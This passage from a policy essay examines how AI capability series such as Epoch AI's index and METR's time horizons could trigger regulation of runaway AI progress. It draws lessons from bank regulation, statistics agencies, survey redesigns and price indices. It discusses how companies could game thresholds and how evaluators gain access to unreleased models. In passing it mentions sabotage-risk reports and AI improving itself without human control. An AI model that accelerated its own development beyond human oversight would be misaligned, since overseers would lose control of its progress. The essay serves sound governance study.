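A rule that compared each year with the one before would never trigger, even though progress had become five times as fast. A fixed baseline avoids this. The rule should fix the baseline years but not the number of points, because whenever Epoch AI recalculates its scores, the regulator has to recalculate the baseline from the new version.

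Anterola and colleagues think the choice of benchmarks is a manageable problem, because Ho and colleagues found that the slope of the index changed little when they varied the benchmarks. METR's estimates for Anthropic vary widely, which is a reason for more caution. More generous testing conditions can also raise new scores more than old ones, for instance if only recent models can use extra inference compute well. The regulator should therefore fix the scaffold and the compute budget along with the baseline, and retest older models whenever either changes.

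### When a company would rather look slow

Measures often become less reliable once people attach consequences to them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this about British monetary policy in 1975, after statistical relationships that the central bank had relied on broke down when it tried to use them for control. High benchmark scores currently help AI companies sell their models, but a company near the rule's threshold would have a reason to score lower.

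The easiest way for a company to stay under the threshold would be to delay a release. Suppose a new model scores 21 points more than its predecessor, released 93 days earlier. Against the baseline of 16.4 points a year, the company is improving just over five times as fast as normal and has crossed the threshold. If it holds the model back for another 30 days, the ratio falls to 3.8, although the model is the same and the company can use it internally in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date on which a model became available inside the company, but that date isn't always public.

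A company could also stop tuning its models for benchmarks. If tuning had added 3 points to the old model's score and the new model was not tuned, a real gain of 21 points would be measured as 18, and the ratio after 93 days would be 4.3. Many companies might stop tuning at about the same time, when a rule takes effect. The rule would then cause the index to show a slowdown even if real progress had not slowed.

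Leaving models unreleased is harder to detect. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A rule based on released models would miss that progress until the company released the model. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also rose when METR included unreleased models. A regulator would need a list of every large training run, with its completion date and scores from a test that the company didn't run itself.

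The data would still arrive late. The progress that led to Mythos happened before Mythos could help with research, so Mythos's score can't show how much the model sped up later work. Anterola and colleagues consider this acceptable for a minimum threshold, because a company that has already crossed it will probably go even faster with its new model. But the delay is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent runaway acceleration. A regulator could get earlier evidence from internal measures, such as the share of research tasks that AI leads, but these are easier for a company to manipulate and less informative about overall progress.

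### Does the cause matter?

All three companies' thresholds require AI to have contributed to the speed-up. To test this, an auditor could check whether the company had started using more compute or hired more researchers, and whether its models had improved especially fast at AI research tasks. Anterola and colleagues suggest some of these checks, but they doubt that a regulator always needs to establish the cause. The risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons grow faster when AI capabilities improve faster, whether the improvement comes from automated research or larger data centres.

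Whether a rule should require proof of what caused an acceleration depends on the rule's purpose. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. That argument applies to any acceleration, whatever its cause. Rules against AI improving itself without human control need evidence of AI's contribution, because progress driven by a one-time purchase of computers won't necessarily cause further progress.

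If a regulator had to prove that AI caused an acceleration before acting, a company could contest the case for months. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was substantially uncertain how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The measured acceleration should therefore be enough to start an investigation, and the cause can then help determine what restrictions follow.

### How bank regulators use a trend

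Bank regulators have used an indicator of this kind for more than a decade. Rapid growth in lending often precedes a banking crisis, so in 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, introduced a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good times. The committee uses the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to the size of the buffer. The gap is the ratio of private debt to a country's annual output, minus its long-term trend.

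The guide recommends no buffer while the gap is below 2 percentage points. Above that, the buffer rises in a straight line until the gap reaches 10 points, where it is 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). If debt is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 points and the recommended buffer is half the maximum, or 1.25 percent. Small measurement errors matter less on a gradual scale like this than with a single threshold, where a one-point error can determine whether the whole requirement applies.

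The credit gap, like the alternative limit of 16.4 points above trend, is based on distance from a trend rather than speed. But regulators recalculate the credit trend as new data arrive, so a long lending boom gradually raises it and makes later lending look normal. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's gap was negative for years because the trend still reflected the boom. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 2 percent in 2023, although the guide alone would have put it at zero.

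The trend is also hard to estimate in real time. In a 2011 study of the United States, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the US Federal Reserve, compared the gap that regulators would have calculated each quarter with the gap calculated years later from the full data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Most came from changes in the estimated trend, and only a small part from corrections to the lending and output data. Decisions depend most on the newest readings, where a trend line has the least data to support it. An AI regulator would have the same problem with any baseline that it kept updating.

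The Basel Committee therefore told national authorities to use the gap as a guide rather than follow it mechanically. European Union law requires authorities to calculate the guide every quarter and take it into account, along with other evidence, when they set the buffer. They may depart from it, but the published number makes an unexplained departure easier to criticise.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

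A trigger is automatic if crossing it starts an obligation, and discretionary if someone first decides whether the obligation should apply. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic triggers, which is consistent with the example of the credit gap: an automatic rule based on it would have set Britain's buffer wrongly for years. But an AI company that interprets its own threshold has a direct interest in the result, whereas banking authorities set buffers for banks they don't own.

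Anthropic's record includes both good and worrying uses of discretion. In 2024, it finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. The change may well have made the tests better, but it also made them less frequent. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a simpler trigger that worked without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

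Outside review doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could publish that criticism but had no power to change the decision.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model is technically below it but obviously dangerous. He still prefers that companies honour their thresholds in cases that "should not count", since a commitment they drop whenever it is inconvenient offers little assurance.

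Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which combined an expert survey with a public consultation, agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted separate thresholds, based on different measures, for closer scrutiny, extra safeguards, and a pause in development and deployment. These views suggest combining automatic and discretionary responses to rates of progress. Results above the trend could automatically start an outside assessment with access to unreleased models, while a regulator would decide whether to impose restrictions. To discourage inaction, the regulator would have to publish its decision and reasons by a deadline, even if it imposed no restrictions. It could also act before results reached the trigger if other evidence justified it.

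The deadline has to be much shorter than in banking, where authorities usually give banks up to 12 months to build a larger buffer. An AI company progressing at five times the baseline rate would make five years of normal progress in those 12 months.

### What counts as "much stronger"?

The legal speed limit that Amodei proposed in November 2026 relies on a waiting period rather than a measured rate of progress. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its voluntary waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company plans to publish a broader policy framework on the pace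 of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

A fixed wait restricts fast progress more than slow progress. If a company develops a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait keeps each model out of research for about half the time until the next one arrives. If it develops one every two months, the next model arrives before the wait ends. A 14-day wait would cover only 8 percent of a six-month interval and 23 percent of a two-month one.

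The law would still need to define "much stronger". Several existing series could help:

| Series | Possible definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 10 points higher | The scale changes, and companies can tune their scores |
| Time horizon | Four times as long on the same tasks | Needs long tasks, and testing takes at least one to two weeks |
| Training compute | Ten times as much | Misses better methods |
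| Pretraining loss | A stated fall on a fixed text | Ignores later training |
| Direct comparison on AI research tasks | The new model does better on three-quarters of them | Needs secret tasks and consistent graders |

The first two definitions are roughly equivalent at five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. Each represents about eight and a half months of progress at the ECI's recent pace.

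The rule also has to specify which earlier model a new one is compared with. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 145, 152 and 161. If the law compared each model only with the one before, the gains of 7 and 9 points would both fall short of a 10-point limit, and a company could keep improving in small steps without ever having to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would solve this. If that was Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview would be 16 points higher and would have to wait.

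A capability index is probably the best first test because it covers many abilities and requires comparing only two models, not measuring a long trend. Comparing models directly on research tasks is closer to the rule's purpose and could catch a model that is unusually good at AI research but has an ordinary overall score. Either test takes time, and a company could use the model for research while awaiting the results. The law could therefore treat every new model that used a large amount of training compute as much stronger until an independent evaluator finds otherwise. Companies would then have a reason to submit models quickly, because a slow evaluation would extend the wait rather than let them avoid it.

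## What official statistics agencies do to keep series trustworthy

An evaluator whose results decide how long a company must wait will come under pressure over when it publishes, which method it uses and whether it admits mistakes. National statistics offices have faced this pressure for decades, because inflation and jobs figures move markets and can embarrass governments. In 1994 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted ten principles for their work. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* lists professional independence, confidentiality and equal access among the values behind them. The principles are too general to settle day-to-day disputes, so countries add more detailed rules.

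### Dates, methods and revisions

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires UK government statisticians to announce their releases in a calendar covering the next 12 months, and to give the exact date and time four weeks ahead where possible. They normally publish at 9.30am on a weekday. People would therefore notice if a minister held back bad figures until after an election. DSIT, the ministry responsible for AI policy, lets ministers see some figures shortly before publication so that they can respond at once, but it publishes a list of who had access. After a serious breach of such rules, the UK's public health agency, UKHSA, has to notify the statistics regulator and explain the breach in writing, according to its *Official statistics release practice policy*.

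A ministry's chief statistician, not its minister, approves the methods, the timing, any major revision and any decision to end a series. When statisticians plan to change a method, they must warn users, explain how much difference the change makes and, where possible, provide a back series by recalculating earlier values with the new method. METR's January 2026 update would have only partly met this standard, because METR re-measured fewer than half of its models.

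Statistics agencies routinely revise their figures. DSIT marks a figure as provisional if it already plans to revise it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate of monthly job growth before all the employers in its sample have replied, then updates it in each of the next two months. Its main consumer price indices, however, are normally final when published, which suits figures that Social Security payments and many private contracts depend on.

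### A parallel run that gave the wrong answer

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. By the early 1990s its questionnaire was badly out of date. Interviewers asked most people whether they had spent the previous week "working or something else", but asked anyone who appeared to be a homemaker about "keeping house" instead (Polivka and Miller 1998, *The CPS after the Redesign*). Some improvements proposed in the 1970s had not been adopted because there was no money to test old and new versions of the survey side by side on a large sample.

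The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau introduced a new questionnaire for their unemployment survey, along with laptops for the interviewers, in January 1994. They had first tested it on a separate sample of 12,000 households from July 1992 to December 1993, while the main survey continued with the old version. Unemployment was higher in the separate sample, and BLS concluded that the new method would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5.

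In January 1994 the two surveys swapped methods. If the new questionnaire really raised unemployment, the separate sample should now have had the lower rate, but its rate was still higher. Something about the separate sample itself was raising the figure. Call this effect P, and call the effect of the new method M:

| Period | Main survey | Separate sample | Separate sample minus main survey |
|---|---|---|---|
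| Before January 1994 | Old method | New method | P + M |
| January to May 1994 | New method | Old method | P − M |

The average of the two gaps is P, and half the difference between them is M. Polivka and Miller estimated P at 0.41 points and M at 0.079, which implies gaps of about 0.49 before the swap and 0.33 after it. M was too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the predicted rise came from the trial rather than the questionnaire. One likely reason is that interviewers in the trial had fewer households to cover and more time to follow up with those that didn't answer at first.

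This calculation assumes that each method had the same effect before and after the swap, an assumption Polivka and Miller could not test with these data. However, a separate analysis based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims also put the effect at about 0.08 points.

The overall unemployment rate barely moved, but some of its components changed a lot. The new method raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69 percent. It also raised the share of unemployed people classed as returning to the job market by nearly 8 percentage points, from about 25 percent. Similarly, a new method for a capability index could shift the hacking scores while barely changing the overall score.

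BLS left its official historical figures unchanged. Polivka and Miller published adjustment factors for researchers who wanted to compare the years before and after 1994. The article with the first estimates (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1994) is still online, with a note that some of them turned out to be inaccurate and a link to the better ones. Anyone who based a decision on the 0.5 estimate in 1994 can still show where it came from.

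The swap did not reveal every problem with the survey. Households answer questions for four months, have eight months off and then answer for four more. Krueger, Mas and Niu found in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* that people were more likely to report looking for work in earlier interviews than in later ones, and that this gap grew over time and jumped after the redesign.

### The reading test of 1986

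The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. In 1986 the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were far below those of 1984, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. Officials checked with other test publishers and state governments, which had seen no such drop, and postponed their report, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

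Several features of the test had changed since 1984, and NAEP had not run the old version alongside the new one. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but did not have the data to estimate the effect of the changes. A 15-member panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their backgrounds. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard University, disagreed. She thought the decline was real and that schools' move away from phonics had hurt weaker young readers.

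NAEP then made the missing comparison in 1988 by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that most of the drop probably came from putting old questions in a new context. Performance had also declined slightly at all three ages, but pupils had made up the loss by 1988. NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its trend report. The study advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure" (quoted in Rothman (1990), *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*), and recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

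NAEP used item response theory, the method behind the ECI, to put different years on one scale. In *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, Haertel (2016), who had chaired the panel, explains that the method could not be relied on when a question moved within the booklet or followed different questions. The method could also become unreliable for AI models if the scaffold, prompt or token limit changed, even if the wording of the tasks stayed the same.

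The officials were probably right about 1986, but they became suspicious mainly because the change was too large to believe. An AI evaluator who withheld every unbelievable result would also withhold the first evidence of a real jump in capability. It would be better to publish such results on time, mark them as unexplained and start checking them immediately.

NAEP now has two tests. The main one follows current ideas about what pupils should learn. A smaller one, the long-term trend assessment, still follows reading objectives from 1979–80 and mathematics objectives from 1981–82, and allows comparisons back to the early 1970s. When NAEP modernised the smaller test in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel, and the results differed by only a few points. The trends from the two tests don't quite match. NAEP dropped science from the older series because its content was seriously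 out of date.

An AI evaluator could likewise keep a small frozen set of tasks alongside a changing one. The frozen set would not last nearly as long as a reading test, because pupils' reading improves slowly, while METR's January tasks were nearly saturated within months.

### How price indices change their basket

Statisticians who measure inflation have to change their measure all the time, because people stop buying some products and start buying others. They do it by chain-linking. Suppose households buy 10 loaves of bread and 4 DVDs in the first year, and by the second year have replaced the DVDs with four months of streaming:

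| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf of bread | £2.00 | £2.10 | £2.20 |
| DVD | £10.00 | £10.50 | – |
| Month of streaming | – | £6.00 | £6.20 |
| Old basket | £60.00 | £63.00 | – |
| New basket | – | £45.00 | £46.80 |
| Chained index | 100 | 105 | 109.2 |

The cost of the old basket rose 5 percent between the first and second years, and the cost of the new one rose 4 percent between the second and third. Multiplying the two changes gives 100 × 1.05 × 1.04 = 109.2. Comparing £46.80 with £60 directly would suggest that prices had fallen by 22 percent, even though every price in the table rose.

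The link depends on the second year, for which the statistician has prices for both baskets. In an AI series, models run on both the old and the new tests provide this overlap. This costs more than it does for prices, because someone has to run the models again, while a statistician only has to record some extra prices.

Chain-linking can also go wrong when the basket changes in response to prices. Suppose two products cost £1 each and people buy 10 of each. One goes on sale at 50p, so the cost of the basket falls from £20 to £15. People now buy 30 of the cheaper product and still buy 10 of the other, and the statistician updates the basket to match. The new basket costs £25 during the sale and £40 after it. The chained index is then 100 × 15/20 × 40/25 = 120, although both products cost £1 again.

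Lewis's complaint about AI benchmarks is similar, since researchers choose tests in response to the models they want to compare. A capability index with many links could therefore drift up or down without any single link looking wrong. If a model from several versions ago can still solve some of the newest tests, one check is to run it on them directly and see whether the result agrees with the chained one.

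### When people stop answering

Even with good rules, a survey can't produce reliable figures if too few people reply. The response rate for the UK Labour Force Survey, which supplies the country's unemployment rate, fell from nearly half of the households approached in 2013 to less than a fifth in 2023. The Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's estimates in October 2023. It brought them back in February 2024, labelled "official statistics in development" to warn users that the survey was still being fixed.

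A low response rate does the most damage when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose unemployment is 4 percent among people who answer a survey and 5 percent among those who don't. If 80 percent respond, the true rate is 4.2 percent, close to the survey's 4 percent. If 17 percent respond, the true rate is 4.8 percent. Statisticians can correct for known differences, such as age or region, but not for those they can't see, and interviewing more people of the kind who answer doesn't reduce the remaining error.

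A steady response rate also matters for measuring trends. If the response rate fell from 80 to 17 percent over ten years while true unemployment stayed at 4.8 percent, the survey could wrongly show unemployment falling.

### When a president dislikes the figures

On 1 August 2025, BLS cut its estimates of US job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said without evidence that the figures were rigged. The revisions were unusually large, but BLS made them through its routine process, and commissioners do not compile the estimates.

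The dismissal showed that the president could fire the head of BLS even though the agency had published its methods and revision schedule. No code of practice removes that weakness. Even if nobody altered a number afterwards, a successor would know that correcting an error might get them fired. An agency in that position may be tempted to delay revisions or make them smaller, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

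The UK Statistics Authority answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. Its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, can withdraw a series' accreditation if its producers stop meeting the standards. This protects the statistics better against quiet interference than against open interference, since a government with a majority could change the law.

### What AI evaluators could copy

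Much of this would be easy to adopt. Organisations outside government can voluntarily apply the UK code's principles and publish a statement of how they do so, so METR and Epoch AI could follow the same practices. AISI is part of DSIT, which already has a chief statistician and a release policy. NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations could supply some of the rules for running an individual test. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal for governments to keep the core data themselves would also be easier to carry out inside an agency that already has such rules than in a new one.

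A publication calendar would need some adjustment because nobody can list next year's AI models by date. The evaluator could publish its overall index on fixed days each quarter and promise each model's result within a stated number of days after getting access. For a 14-day wait, the deadline might be day 10. If the result was late, the evaluator would have to say so that day and explain why.

The rule on early access is at least as important. A company usually has to check an evaluation for trade secrets before publication, so it sees the result first and can dispute it. Publishing a list of everyone who saw the draft and the changes they requested would let readers judge how much the company influenced the report. The company could ask for redactions, but the evaluator would decide the score and the publication date.

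Evaluators should also keep every published version of a series, which economists call a vintage. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, for example, has three vintages. A complete archive would show how large revisions usually are, so a regulator could avoid setting a trigger so close to current models' scores that an ordinary revision would change who is covered.

The price index is a better model for triggers than the jobs figures are. A rule could treat the first published score, from a named version of the test, as final for legal purposes, while the evaluator kept correcting the public series. The rule should make an exception for errors above a size stated in advance, because otherwise a typing mistake could keep a company under restrictions.

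Parallel runs can give a cleaner comparison with AI models than with people. NAEP had to give its two versions to different pupils and rely on the groups being alike. An evaluator can give both tests to the same model, in either order, because a model that starts each attempt fresh carries nothing over from the first test. METR did this when it ran models on the same tasks in two software systems.

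But the staff who run the tests do remember, and the 1994 survey shows why that matters. The team that built a new test may watch it more closely, fix failed runs faster and spend longer on the scaffold. The evaluator would then mistake the effect of this extra care for a difference between the tests. The evaluator could have two teams each run one test and then swap halfway through, as the two American surveys swapped questionnaires.

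### Few models, and companies that hold the data

One false answer hardly changes the results of a survey of 60,000 households. But there may be only ten or so important new AI models in a year, from a handful of companies, so one wrong score or one refusal to take part can change the results substantially. Suppose four companies improve by 10, 12, 14 and 24 index points in a year, an average of 15. If the company that improved most refuses to take part, the average falls to 12 and the highest figure to 14. Refusals are also unlikely to be random, because the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. Voluntary participation might be good enough for research, but participation needs to be mandatory if the series can trigger legal requirements.

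An AI test can also change the models it measures. Krueger and colleagues' finding suggests that even household surveys change their respondents, and AI developers can go further by spending months training a model for its next test. NAEP never reuses a question it has released. AI evaluators need a stricter rule, because testing a model on its developer's computers may reveal the questions to the developer even if nobody publishes them. Evaluators would have to run the model on hardware they control, or get enforceable guarantees that the developer won't keep the questions.

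The greatest difficulty comes from the sixth UN principle, which requires that data statisticians collect about individual people or companies stay confidential and be used only for statistical purposes. An employer can tell BLS the truth about layoffs because BLS won't pass the answer to a regulator. A trigger conflicts with this principle because it uses a measurement of one company's model to impose a duty on that company.

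Publishing only industry totals would not solve this, because there are so few companies. If two companies report their training compute and an agency publishes the total, each can subtract its own figure and learn its rival's. With four companies, three would have to share their figures to work out the fourth's, but if one company was much larger than the rest, outsiders could often make a good guess at its figure.

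I would therefore separate the two kinds of data from the start. The regulator should use its own legal powers to collect scores that can trigger a duty, an independent evaluator should run the tests, and companies should know beforehand what the results may lead to. A statistics office could collect the information that depends on candid answers, such as how researchers divide their time or how much of their work they hand to AI agents, and promise never to use it against the company that supplied it. The regulator couldn't use these answers to enforce a rule against any one company, but it could learn from them that the tests behind the rule had stopped measuring what matters.

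## Who pays for the series and who gives access to the models

Most capability series that a regulator could use today do not belong to a regulator or a statistics office. METR produces the time horizons, and Epoch AI produces the ECI and the main public estimates of training compute. Both are small nonprofits that depend on donors for money and on AI companies for early or internal access to models.

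### Two small nonprofits

METR's first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organisation TED. METR shared the grant with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and its share was about $17 million. METR now also lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI among its supporters, and it earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office. AISI and the AI Office, which may one day rely on METR's figures, therefore already provide some of its income.

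METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has tightened its rule about their employees. Its founder, posting online as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR would accept gifts from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization now refuses any donation made by a frontier AI company's employee or at an employee's direction. This probably costs METR a lot of money, since many people who worry about AI and have money to give earned it at those companies.

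The companies give METR large amounts of free tokens, but METR could do without them for its basic series. Measuring one model's time horizon takes about 1,000 runs. If each run used 10 million tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's cyber range runs, the measurement would cost about $8,500. However, METR can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released.

Staffing limits the work more than tokens do. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues had 11 contributors, so one revision took at least some of the time of a good part of the organisation. Barnes has written that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies pay so much. For 2026, METR sought about $5 million for each of its three areas of work.

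METR warns that, because of this limited capacity, it may measure a model long after release or not at all. It prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. That is sensible for a nonprofit, but a rule that compares each new model with earlier ones can't work if some of the measurements are missing.

Epoch AI is of similar size. According to its *2024 Impact Report*, it raised $7 million that year, spent $3 million and hired ten people, and it planned to have 27 full-time staff by the end of 2025 if fundraising went well. In 2024 it added more than 1,200 AI models to its database but only about 170 estimates of training compute. Unlike METR, it openly seeks funding from industry as well as from governments and foundations.

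### What Epoch AI changed after FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath showed what can go wrong with industry money. The contract prevented Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, so the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of it late. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that promise.

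Epoch AI then published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and could see their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who could see their work.

Withholding the solutions to 50 problems is better than relying on a promise not to train on solutions, because a model that had trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. But the check would catch only a large advantage from such training. If a model's true solve rate is 40 percent and Epoch AI compares its score on the 50 with its score on 250 others of the same difficulty, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could be due to chance.

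Running the test independently helped more. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25 percent for o3, but the released version scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more compute and on a different selection of problems, so the lower score didn't show that it had cheated. Still, a company's headline figure may be a poor guide to the product customers can buy.

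### Three trackers that stopped

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, began collecting results from AI papers to chart progress on dozens of tasks. Updates stopped after Peter Eckersley, who led the project, left EFF in 2018. Because EFF had published the data openly, another tracker, Papers with Code, could copy them into its own leaderboards.

Papers with Code became far larger than EFF's project. Volunteers and software matched research papers with their code and benchmark results. Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in 2019, then closed it in July 2025 and redirected its address to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Copies of the data survive, but thousands of links in papers and articles no longer lead to the tables they cite. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, launched a replacement that listed popular papers but at first didn't continue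 the leaderboards.

Hugging Face had already ended a tracker of its own. Its Open LLM Leaderboard ran the same tests on the same hardware for every open-weight model that people submitted. In June 2024, a year after the launch, Hugging Face replaced all six tests because they were becoming too easy for the models. In March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models, it retired the leaderboard. Its staff thought the tests were becoming obsolete and might lead developers to improve the wrong things. The results are still available to download.

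None of these projects obviously ended for lack of money. EFF's project relied heavily on one person, Meta could easily have afforded Papers with Code, and Hugging Face stopped because it no longer believed in the measure. Only Hugging Face had what a statistics office would recognise as a good reason to end a series, although it could have kept testing a few leading models on the old tasks to link the old results with any later measure.

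### How the Mauna Loa record survived

The record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, has lasted since 1958 despite worse money problems. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography started it. Budget cuts interrupted the measurements for about three months in 1964. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation questioned whether it should pay for routine monitoring, which produces few new discoveries in any one year. Keeling's son Ralph, who took over the record, appealed to the public for donations in 2013. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that would have ended funding for the observatory.

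Keeling's stubbornness and duplicate measurements both did a lot to keep the record going. The US agency NOAA started its own measurements on the same mountain in 1974, so either organisation could lose its funding without ending the record, and each could check the other's readings. When lava cut off the observatory in 2022, scientists measured from a neighbouring volcano until they could restore power.

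AI has nothing quite like this. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's ECI measure related things, but neither could take over from the other, and the two organisations aren't fully separate. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the method behind the ECI, now works at METR. An AI series does have one advantage over the Mauna Loa record, because an evaluator who has kept a copy of a model can test it ten years later, while nobody could go back and sample the air of spring 1964.

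### What each level of access allows

An evaluator can measure only the models it can reach:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the series can include |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, usually with safeguards on | Released models, some time after release |
| Early access | The model days or weeks before release, sometimes without safeguards | Released models, on the day of release |
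| Staff-like access | Internal tools, records and interviews | Unreleased models and the company's own data, if it allows publication |

Access makes a visible difference to how quickly METR publishes. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released the model. METR's log of updates shows when this result and four others appeared:

| Model | Release | METR's result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None |
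| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

Only the first of these results would have arrived within a 14-day wait. At METR's latest doubling time, the longest time horizon grows by about 60 percent in 77 days, so the slowest result was probably out of date as a measure of the frontier when it arrived.

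In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability matters most for a measurement series, and METR's first long stay at Anthropic was a single investigation that METR can't easily repeat.

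### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic's only payment was free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

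METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. The figures for those models are therefore Anthropic's own scores. METR could question the staff who produced them, but it did not rerun the tests.

Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it used that right. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that this information could help other companies go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

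The right to point out redactions matters because, without it, a report with its best evidence removed would look complete, and readers might take the weaker public evidence for the whole case. But knowing that evidence was removed doesn't let readers assess it. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic and METR had also planned a check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped it, and METR reached no conclusion. METR disclosed the cancellation. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

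METR admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. So far, Anthropic hasn't punished criticism. In May, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR's team access. That is encouraging, but Anthropic could change its mind at any time, and a regulator shouldn't write a rule that depends on one company's goodwill.

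The exercise took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it at five companies every quarter would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time people, roughly half of the technical staff METR lists.

An evaluator that holds companies' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent many of its credits. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and now spends more on security. Every evaluator with this kind of access will have similar costs, which leave less money for measurement.

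### How unreleased models distort a public series

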